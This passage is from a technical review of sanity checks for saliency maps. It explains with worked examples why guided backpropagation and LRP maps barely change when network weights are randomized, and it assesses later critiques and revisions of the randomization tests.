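If the partial-copy account is right, guided backpropagation maps should not depend on the top layers of a network but should depend somewhat on the bottom layers, where the trained filters determine which image patches remain in the map. Adebayo and colleagues' original tests seemed to contradict this, because they found practically no change at any depth. But *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports a bug in the code for those tests that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomized. The bug may also have affected the hand X-ray result, which used a completely random network for comparison. The finding that the maps ignore the top layers still holds, because Sixt and colleagues also saw this in their own VGG-16 maps.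 Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights more than the first results suggested, but mostly on weights that do little to distinguish between classes.

### How the class disappears on the way down

One common version of LRP, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions when it passes a class's score down to the layer below. If hᵢ is the activation of lower unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to upper unit j, then unit i receives this share of unit j's score:

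max(0, wᵢⱼhᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wₖⱼhₖ)

The shares are never negative, and for each upper unit they add up to one. Suppose that every layer has two units. The first passes 70 per cent of its score to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second passes on 40 and 60 per cent. As a matrix, with one row for each upper unit, this is

A = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.4, 0.6]]

and the scores (a, b) become (0.7a + 0.4b, 0.3a + 0.6b). Let (1, 0) stand for the class "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and for simplicity use the same matrix at every layer:

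| Layers passed | Start at "cat" | Start at "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each step shrinks the gap between the two columns to 30 per cent of its previous size, and both columns approach (4/7, 3/7), or about (0.571, 0.429). After four layers, a viewer could not tell the cat's map from the dog's. Randomizing the top weights would barely change the map, because it only changes the starting scores, and all starting scores lead to nearly the same result.

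Negative numbers can prevent this. If the 0.3 in the matrix becomes −0.3, the two starts reach (−0.066, −0.238) and (0.317, −0.145) after four steps, which are about 81 degrees apart. One negative entry isn't enough in every matrix, but without any, the scores are unlikely to stay apart.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for layers that differ from one another. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are at right angles, the product of the sequence approaches a matrix of rank 1. This matrix has the form cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ, so multiplying it by any vector v gives c(γᵀv), a multiple of c. The class can change the multiple, but the software rescales a saliency map before display, so the viewer sees c whatever the class. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone of directions,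 each further matrix confines the result to a narrower cone inside it, and in the limit only one direction is left.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the theorem doesn't show how far the process gets in practice. To find out, Sixt and colleagues devised a measure that they call cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the scores at a chosen layer with two lists of random numbers, sent both back through the same network for the same image, and compared the results a and b at every lower layer:

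cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that both lists point in the same direction and only their size still depends on the start. After four layers, the two results in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.9999.

They tested a small six-layer network (four convolutional layers and two dense ones) on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They also tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 (a deep network with connections that skip layers) on ImageNet. They used 200 validation images and five random vectors for each. Nearly all the modified backpropagation methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, including Deep Taylor Decomposition (which uses the z⁺ rule in most layers), guided backpropagation and the usual versions of LRP. For LRP with the z⁺ rule, the median cosine similarity was within one millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network.

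Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by comparing maps. For VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat and a dog, they compared the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". With both maps scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the absolute differences over all pixels added up to 0.000371. Across the test images, the converging methods produced almost the same map for the correct class as for a random one, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In the weight test, their SSIM stayed close to 1 even when some convolutional layers were random. Random weights in the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map, as the formula c(γᵀv) allows, so Sixt and colleagues compared each map with both the original and the inverted original and kept the higher SSIM.

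DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that escaped. It measures how far each activation differs from its value on a reference input, such as a blank or blurred image, and it keeps positive and negative scores in separate lists. For a unit whose activation is above the reference value, the rule is roughly

positive score below = W⁺ × (positive scores above) + W⁻ × (negative scores above)

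where W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A negative weight turns a negative score into a positive one, so the two lists keep feeding into each other. Sixt and colleagues then removed this exchange, so that positive scores went only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative weights. The altered DeepLIFT converged about as fast as any method they tested. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because they changed one part of a working method and the failure appeared.

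The plain gradient avoids this problem too, because its matrices contain both positive and negative weights. Methods built on the gradient, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, avoid it as well. So does the basic LRP rule, which does not separate positive from negative contributions, because in a ReLU network it amounts to gradient times input.

Several researchers have tried to fix LRP, with limited success. One popular method uses the basic rule in the dense layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the weights then changes the map, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or dimmer, while the fine detail inside each region stays the same. On ResNet-50, the method does not solve the problem.

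The theorem may also explain why SplitLRP fails, since its two networks have no negative weights, which is close to the case the theorem describes. The exploding gradients that Zimmermann and Loho blamed could contribute too, because a product of large positive matrices grows and converges at the same time.

The theorem in *When Explanations Lie* does not cover every method the paper compares. Guided backpropagation is not a plain chain of matrices, because the backward ReLU acts on the signal itself, so Sixt and colleagues defer to Nie and colleagues' explanation of it. They could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution and relied on measurements from a single set of weights. They also note that convergence may be harmless in some uses. A network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may depend on local features found in early layers, and the scan does not contain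 a second class that the map could confuse with the first.

### The input as a multiplier

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input do not converge, yet the shape of a bird remained visible in their maps after the weights had become random. Consider a four-pixel image, a gradient from a trained network and a gradient from a random one:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
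| Input | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Trained gradient | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Random gradient | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Input × trained gradient | 0.5 | −1.6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Input × random gradient | −0.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0 |

Both products rank the pixels by absolute value in the order 3, 2, 1, 4, which is also the order of the input's brightness. On absolute values, multiplying by the input raises the rank correlation from 0.4 for the two gradients alone to 1.0 for the products. With the signs kept, the correlation is −0.8 for the gradients and only 0.2 for the products.

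Adebayo and colleagues did the same with real images, multiplying each by two different random vectors, and found that the input's structure dominated the result.

The dispute over signs began with the workshop paper, in which Adebayo and colleagues claimed that random and trained networks give visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that this claim depended on two choices in the analysis. Their reply covered only Integrated Gradients and MNIST.

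Their first objection concerns black pixels, which score exactly zero when the baseline is black, whatever the network. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most of their pixels before the network has contributed anything. The effect on rank correlation is large. For two long lists that share a fraction q of zeros and otherwise contain unrelated positive numbers, the expected value is about

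ρ = 3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

which is 0.86 for q = 0.5 and 0.98 for q = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly found the same by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half of the entries were shared zeros. The near-perfect correlations in the workshop paper were therefore mostly a fact about black ink on white paper, or here the reverse.

They then computed the correlation over only the pixels that were not black, still using absolute values, for 50 digits. The correlation between trained and randomized maps dropped as soon as the output layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4. To see where the 0.4 came from, they multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424 between the products. A trained network's map was thus about as similar to a random network's map as two random maps are to each other, and the pixel values accounted for all of the similarity.

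The second objection is that taking absolute values discards the signs. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly also drew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the randomization went on. In the trained network's map, whole strokes had one sign, while the random networks' maps looked broken up.

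Sundararajan and Taly are right about the numbers, but that does not help an analyst who sees only absolute values. They say that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy. They also call for more work on how to draw the maps and how viewers read them. Even a signed map hides the overall size of the scores, because the software stretches every map to the full colour range. The scores add up to the change in the logit, and in their examples that sum fell towards zero as the weights became random, but the maps do not show this drop.

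In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the multiplier (x − x′) by running Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without it. They randomized the network from the top down. From the third step on, the maps without the multiplier looked like noise, while the usual maps still showed the object. Removing the multiplier also cut SSIM by about half. When they trained a digit classifier on shuffled labels, the usual map still showed the shape of the digit, but the map without the multiplier did not.

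The same factor affects DeepLIFT, which avoids convergence but multiplies by the difference from its reference input. Without the multiplier, DeepLIFT's maps changed clearly when the weights were randomized. However, removing (x − x′) from Integrated Gradients means that its scores no longer add up to the change in the output, and they measure sensitivity instead of contribution. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions, which seems sensible because a shape that appears only with the multiplier probably comes from the photograph.

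Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested text, using BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients scores every number in the list, and the analyst adds these scores to get one per word. With random weights, the maps changed completely, with or without the multiplier, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero. The researchers give two reasons. An embedding has no visible outline for the multiplier to carry over, and positive and negative scores cancel when added.

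They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but their main comparison uses cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images. They also computed signed rank correlation for both, and it fell to about zero for the image maps as well after the first step. The averages cover only ten examples of each kind. The experiment does show that the multiplier causes much more trouble when people look at the map as a picture than when they read a list of signed scores.

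### Edges from convolution alone

The plain gradient has neither a backward ReLU nor a multiplier, and it passed the weight test. In some networks it can still resemble an edge picture. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter w, which slides over a grey image. A ReLU follows at each position, and the output is the sum of all the results:

S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

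Here ∗ stands for convolution. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient for one pixel is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

This formula includes the on-off pattern of the nine ReLU units around the pixel, but not the pixel's brightness. In an evenly lit area, the nine units are either all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, and the gradient takes other values.

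A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the filter multiply the left neighbour by 0.2, the pixel itself by 0.4 and the right neighbour by −0.5, and apply it to a row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 5:

…, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, …

In the flat parts the filter returns 0.1 times the brightness, which is positive, so the units are on. At the last dark pixel it returns 0.2 + 0.4 − 2.5 = −1.9, and at the first bright pixel 0.2 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.3, so those two units are off. The gradient is 0.1 throughout the flat parts. Around the jump it is −0.1 and −0.5 for the last two dark pixels, then 0.2 and 0.6 for the first two bright ones. Other weights would give other numbers, and some would keep every unit near the jump on, but any variation in the gradient can only appear near the jump.

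Both the convolution and the ReLU are needed to produce these edge-like maps. In a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise and Integrated Gradients gives a noisy copy of the input. In the one-filter network, Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all looked like edge pictures.

They suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks. The theorem of Nie and colleagues shows that it need not, since the plain gradient in their random network is noise. The two networks differ in their output weights. The one-filter network sums all positions with the same weight, so a uniform area gets a uniform gradient and the edges stand out. In the network of Nie and colleagues, every filter has a separate random weight at every position, so the gradient is noisy in uniform areas too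 and hides the edges. Convolution can thus explain why a random network's map might show edges, but not, by itself, why guided backpropagation failed and the gradient passed.

### One explanation for all the modified rules?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, object that each existing theory covers only some methods. The proof by Nie and colleagues does not apply to LRP, and the theorem of Sixt and colleagues does not apply to guided backpropagation, even though the two methods produce very similar-looking maps. Zheng and colleagues propose a common cause, which they call the negative filtering rule. A method follows this rule if, at each layer, it deletes terms from the ordinary backward pass in a way that makes the signal more similar to the layer's activations, as measured by their inner product.

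They show that four methods fit the definition. Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals. RectGrad, a stricter variant, deletes every signal whose product with the activation is below a threshold. LRP with the z⁺ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition delete the contributions of negative weights. In all four, according to the paper, the signal comes to resemble the activations layer after layer, and the finished map resembles the input. Zheng and colleagues call this resemblance alignment and measure it by the cosine similarity between the map and the image.

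Two theorems support the idea. The first extends the result of Nie and colleagues. In a random network with one hidden layer and many filters, any method that follows the rule returns approximately the input if the weights have mean zero and favour no direction. Gaussian weights are one example. The second theorem is meant to extend the argument to deeper networks. If a layer's weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, a signal that matches the layer's activations produces a map at least as well aligned with the input as the map produced by a signal of independent random values.

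A test of the theory on VGG-16 replaced the plain gradient rule with a filtering rule one layer at a time, from the top down. Alignment with the input rose as more layers were replaced, whether the filtering rule was guided backpropagation, RectGrad or the z⁺ rule. Alignment was clearly higher in a random network than in a trained one. The theory predicts this because random weight vectors are almost at right angles to each other and nearly equal in length, while trained ones are less so. It also explains the results of the weight test, since random weights in the top layers don't disturb the alignment.

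Zheng and colleagues also claim that their theory predicts new behaviour better than its rivals. To test it against Nie and colleagues' theory, they drew random weights from three distributions: a Gaussian, a ring-shaped distribution that favours no direction, and a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 for each weight, which favours some directions. Gaussian and ring weights gave similar alignment, and uniform weights gave much less. This is a useful extension, but it hardly refutes the older theory, because Nie and colleagues proved that Gaussian weights are sufficient for recovering the image, and their theorem does not cover other distributions.

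Zheng and colleagues challenged Sixt and colleagues' explanation by deleting weights instead of randomizing them. In dense layers they kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs, and in convolutional layers only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost far more of their content than they did with random weights. Zheng and colleagues argue that if the chain of matrices had converged to rank 1, no change at the top, including deletion, should have affected the map. This is a fair challenge as long as the deletions stay above the layers whose product has already converged. Deletions further down can produce columns of zeros, which Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes. The results for guided backpropagation and RectGrad don't count against the theorem, because it never covered those methods. A third experiment tests the idea that the maps survive because large activations do.

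The new account explains with one theory what previously took two, and its layer-by-layer measurements support it. But its proofs concern networks with one hidden layer, and for trained networks it depends on experiments, as the older theories do. It also doesn't explain why DeepLIFT stopped working when Sixt and colleagues separated its positive and negative scores, a failure their theory had predicted.

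Zheng and colleagues judge the maps more favorably. They argue that a modified backpropagation map shows the input information that the model used, and that people go wrong only when they read it as a list of importance scores. As evidence, they fed guided backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When the network's evidence for its original decision changed little, that decision was more likely to have been correct. The maps therefore carry some information about what gets through the network. But "used" seems too strong. If randomizing the top layers leaves the map unchanged, the map can at most show what the lower layers passed upward, and the decision between a cat and a dog depends on what the top layers do with it.

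## Can the randomization tests themselves mislead?

In the weight test, high similarity between the maps of a trained and a randomized network counts as a sign that the attribution method does not depend on the weights. But the maps can also be similar because both networks respond to the same part of the image, in which case a faithful method would produce nearly the same map for each. Low similarity is ambiguous too, because two noisy maps will differ even if the noise has little to do with the prediction.

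### One object in the middle of the picture

A network trained to read handwritten digits on an empty background has to use the strokes, because the image contains nothing else. An untrained network may also respond to the strokes, and a faithful map would then highlight the digit for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the two maps would be alike and both correct, so we could learn nothing about the method from their similarity. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, whose photographs often show a single centred object that matches the label.

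They describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. The graph has four quantities: the task, the image, the network (trained or random) and the saliency map. The image and the network both influence the map. The task influences the network, which learned it, and also the image, because researchers test a digit classifier on digits. A route therefore leads from the network back to the task, on to the image and from there to the map. Statisticians call this a back-door path. It can make the network and the map vary together for reasons other than the network's effect on the map. The usual remedy is to measure the effect separately for each task and average the results:

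effect of training on the map of x = Σₜ P(t | x) × [E(x, Mₜ) − E(x, M′)]

Here E(x, M) is the map of image x for network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. The original experiments measured only the term of this sum for the dataset's usual task, which can be close to zero while other terms are large.

Yona and Greenfeld call this "confounding", which is slightly misleading. The weight test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the back-door path in their graph. But the formula does show that the effect of training depends on the task, so a method that fails on one task may pass on another, and this is enough to support their argument.

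They designed tasks in which a trained network must use a part of the image that a random network would not be expected to rely on more than other parts. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with 50% probability and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On whole digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's, whereas an ordinary digit classifier's maps look much like a random network's.

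In another task, each digit appeared with a rectangle, an empty circle or no added shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Both reached 99 per cent test accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's.

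For photographs, Yona and Greenfeld divided ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five, the first including espresso and banana and the second including baboon and payphone. Each new image combined a picture from each group in random positions, and its label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these images until it reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For an espresso beside a baboon, the fine-tuned network's guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random ResNet-18 and for the ImageNet network before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

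The plain gradient also passed all of these checks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. A network can only do well on their tasks by using one object and not the other, so the experimenter knows roughly what a correct map looks like, which is rare in this field.

The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, for two attribution methods, and does not cover the label test. But it provides a counterexample, which is enough to refute the strongest claim by Adebayo and colleagues, who wrote in their abstract that some methods are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data.

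The narrower finding, that guided backpropagation ignores the top layers, still holds. A network that learned to classify the added shape can stop responding to the digit in its early layers, and the digit then disappears from the guided backpropagation map, as Nie and colleagues' account predicts. An ordinary ImageNet network has to recognize both cats and dogs, so it can't filter out either animal in its early layers, and its guided backpropagation maps for the two classes look nearly identical. Guided backpropagation can therefore show what a network has learned to ignore altogether, but it is poor at showing why the network predicted one class rather than another.

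### What survives below the random layers

Because the lower layers keep their training until late in a cascade, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same. They write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the lower part, still trained, and g is the upper part, now random. If φ does not respond to a pixel, then no choice of g can make the whole network respond to it. A faithful method has to give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization, and every such pixel makes the two maps more alike.

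As an illustration, they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest, using five different sets of random values. They drew LRP maps for photographs of a tench (a freshwater fish), a golf ball and a church. Both before and after randomization, the lake surface, skin and grass had low scores, while the outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers and a flagstick stood out. A map that explained only the activations at layer 12, with no class involved, showed a similar pattern.

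Strong activations also tend to survive. A unit in the first random layer adds up the activations below it, each multiplied by a random weight, and a weak activation needs an unusually large weight to match a strong one. Theorem 2 in the paper puts a number on this. Suppose that every activation in a strong group is at least K times as large as every activation in a weak group, and that the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution to the unit is positive, the probability that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most

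1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of weak activations / number of strong activations)

Take a tenfold gap and two groups of equal size, so that K = 10 and γ = 1:

1. Each group's total is a sum of normal variables, so it is also normal with mean zero. The weak group's total has at most one tenth of the strong group's standard deviation.
2. The ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution, which is where the arctangent comes from.
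3. arctan(10) is about 1.471, and dividing by π gives 0.468.
4. The probability is 0.5 − 0.468, or about 3.2 per cent.

The theorem's wording also requires the strong total to be positive, which would halve the probability to 1.6 per cent. The proof in the supplement by Binder and colleagues takes the sign as given, which leads to 3.2 per cent. If signs don't matter, as in a map of absolute values, the probability is about 6.3 per cent.

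The bound also depends on group size. With a hundred weak activations for every strong one, the bound for the totals rises to 25 per cent. But a viewer compares how bright two regions look, which corresponds to the average per activation. For averages, the ratio inside γ is inverted and the bound falls to 0.3 per cent. Binder and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found low values.

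The theorem covers only the activation of a single unit. To connect activations to maps, Binder and colleagues prove that an input that contributes more to a unit receives at least as large a score under gradient times input, Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) and one version of LRP. They don't prove this for guided backpropagation, and for whole networks they rely on examples like the tench.

Some networks also let signals bypass the randomized weights. In a residual network such as ResNet-34, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, carried by a skip connection. Randomizing the block's weights does not affect the copy. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in the last block of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that came through the skip connection was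 practically unchanged, while the part that came through the random weights had changed a great deal but was too weak to affect the total. Because the network was still computing much the same thing, a faithful map had to look much the same.

This example is a stronger objection to randomizing each layer separately than to cascading randomization. A cascade randomizes the output layer first, so the original logits can't survive, although skip connections still carry the lower layers' features upward.

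The argument accounts for only a moderate similarity between maps made before and after randomization. Randomizing the output layer should turn evidence for a class into evidence against it about half the time, so a faithful map with signed scores should change even if the same regions stay prominent. Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worse for absolute values, and Sundararajan and Taly had criticized the early results on this point. Surviving structure also does not explain the nearly identical LRP maps that Sixt and colleagues drew for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", because that comparison involved no randomization.

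### Passing by being noisy

In the formula for SSIM, only one factor depends on how the two maps vary together:

(2σₐb + c₂) / (σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)

Binder and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that the covariance σₐb is not negative. SSIM is then closest to zero when the covariance is zero, where it is at most c₂ / (σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂). With the usual c₂ of 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1, and a variance of 0.04 in both maps, this bound is about 0.011. Independent noise has zero covariance, so a method that covers the image with random dots would get close to the best possible score on the weight test.

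A method that ignores the network can appear to pass a randomization test if its maps are noisy, because the noise lowers the similarity between them. For example, a method might draw an edge picture of the photograph and add fresh noise each time. If the edge picture has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 9, each map has a total variance of 10. The two maps share only the edges, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.1. Without the noise, the correlation would be 1.

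The similarity score thus depends on both how much randomization changed the map and how noisy the map already was. Switching to Spearman correlation or mean squared difference doesn't help much, because Binder and colleagues prove the same result for both. Two unrelated maps with mean zero and a root mean square of 1 have an expected squared difference of 2, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value.

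They attribute this to gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep ReLU network changes so erratically that it resembles noise. The effect also occurs in gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, in Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Someone who tunes an attribution method for the lowest possible similarity may therefore end up with the noisiest settings.

Unlike random dots, though, the gradient is always the same for a given network and image, so if it changes after randomization, it changes because the weights did. The plain gradient's pass is therefore valid, but passing by a wide margin doesn't count further in its favor.

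Some methods do add fresh randomness, because they estimate scores from a sample of altered inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) includes a control for this randomness in methods that remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. The researchers computed the original model's scores twice and compared the results to measure how much they differed because of sampling alone. They concluded that these methods reliably pass the weight test. The same control would expose the edge picture with added noise, because two maps of the unchanged network would already differ. It would not detect gradient shattering, because the gradient is the same both times.

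A similarity measure can also make a large change look small. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested maps from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. After full randomization, the network's built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original. But the rank correlation between patches had turned negative, and the top 10 per cent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, compared with 0.10 by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor choice for smooth maps without negative values because, as vectors, they all point in broadly the same direction. For example, the lists (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.0, 1.2) rank their entries in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

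*Playing the Network Backward* responds to the criticism of SSIM by leaving it out and reporting the rank correlation of absolute scores together with HOG. This does not address the noise problem, because Binder and colleagues proved that rank correlation has the same weakness. The paper's stated reason for omitting SSIM is that structure from the input and the scale of the activations can survive top-down randomization, but that is a problem with the procedure and affects every similarity measure.

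### A conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues looked for these faults because the weight test disagreed with occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring regions and measure how far the class probability falls. They ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores and replaced each with the same region from a blurred copy of the image. Blurring removes texture but preserves colour, so the altered image stays closer to a real photograph than one with random patches. They ran the test with region sizes of 8 and 15 pixels.

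Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. On the weight test, guided backpropagation had done worse than these three methods. Binder and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two problems above: noise makes the gradient methods look better on the weight test, and the features that survive randomization make methods with cleaner maps look worse.

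They also warn that occlusion testing is an imperfect criterion. Occluded images are unnatural, and the measurements depend on how the regions are covered. They cover regions by blurring, which destroys edges and texture, so a map that merely traces strong edges would tend to pick regions whose loss hurts almost any classifier. Guided backpropagation produces maps of that kind. An edge detector would have been a good control, but they compared only attribution methods, so we can't tell how much of guided backpropagation's success depends on the particular network.

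Binder and colleagues still see an advantage in occlusion, which covers pixels, because it tests the network that people will use. Randomization produces a network that nobody would deploy, and they doubt that the result bears on any practical use of the original. Their doubt goes too far, because debugging requires a map that depends on the weights, and occlusion cannot show that a map does.

### Two attempts to repair the weight test

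Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test's faults while keeping its basic idea. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. They first reversed the order of randomization, starting with the layer nearest the input, so that trained features could not pass up through the network. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to chance after the first step in either order, but SSIM fell faster when randomization began at the input. The maps of guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had hardly reacted to random top layers, now changed much more. This fits the earlier evidence that both methods depend mainly on the lower layers. The ranking of the attribution methods changed only slightly.

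They then proposed a smooth version of the test to deal with noise. It applies SmoothGrad's averaging to every method before comparing the maps:

smooth score = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + ηᵢ, f), (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + ηᵢ, f̂) )

E is the map, f is the trained network, f̂ is the randomized one, each ηᵢ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, and ρ is a similarity measure, here SSIM. A lower score means the map is more sensitive to the weights. Scores changed little beyond N = 50, which Hedström and colleagues recommend.

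Averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably but barely changed it for modified backpropagation, as the noise argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either the averaging left a lot of noise in the maps, or noise explains less of the difference between methods than Binder and colleagues' theorem might suggest. Averaging also changes the method being tested, and Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a result for denoised maps may not represent the maps people see.

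Their efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

efficient score = (H(ê) − H(e)) / H(e)

H(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here e is the trained network's map and ê is the random network's. To compute the entropy H, the software sorts all pixel scores into 100 bins, and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly over many. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's predictions are less certain, so a faithful map of it should carry less information and have higher entropy. A positive score is therefore good. The test needs only two maps per image.

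They applied it to ten attribution methods and a control that assigned random scores, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the small network LeNet on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method ranked best in every setting. The rankings differed considerably from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved above both the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the best-known result from 2018. The random control ranked lower than it had under the original test, as it should, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the basic version of LRP scored slightly worse than it in some settings.

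To compare the tests themselves, Hedström and colleagues measured reliability. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a minor change to the images or weights, and clearly different ones after a disruptive change. A perfect test would score 1. They used four sets of attribution methods for each network, and the averages over those sets are:

| Network and data | Original test | Smooth version | Efficient version |
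|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Each version beat the original in 12 of the 16 comparisons. On ImageNet, however, the average differences are 0.02 or less, while the individual scores typically have standard deviations of 0.04 or 0.05. Almost all of the efficient version's advantage comes from the small networks. Reliability also isn't enough, because a test can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing.

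### Is entropy a sound substitute?

Histogram entropy depends on how many pixels have each score and not on where those pixels are. Suppose a trained network's map of four pixels is (9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the software uses ten equal bins. Compare two maps that a random network might produce:

| | Map | Entropy | Efficient score | Rank correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.56 | | |
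| Random network, case A | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 9) | 0.56 | 0 | −1 |
| Random network, case B | (9, 6, 3, 1) | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1 |

In case A the bright pixel has moved to the other end of the image and the ranking has reversed, but the efficient score is 0, the same as for an unchanged map. In case B the score is high even though the ranking is unchanged. Real maps are less extreme, but the formula allows both errors.

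This may also explain why guided backpropagation did so well. Nie and colleagues found that training removes much of the background from its maps. Random weights bring it back. A blank background puts many pixels into one bin, so when the background returns, the scores spread over more bins and entropy rises. Randomizing the weights does cause that rise, but the random network's map would still be a recognizable picture of the photograph, so the higher entropy probably doesn't mean that the map has lost its information.

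The control with random scores points to another weakness. Its maps come from the same distribution before and after the network is randomized, so its efficient score should be about zero. Any method that ranked below it must have scored around zero or less, so its maps became no more complex, or even simpler, when the network was random. Grad-CAM did so in some settings. The more plausible explanation is that a faithful map of a random network need not have higher entropy, rather than that Grad-CAM depends on the model no more than random numbers do.

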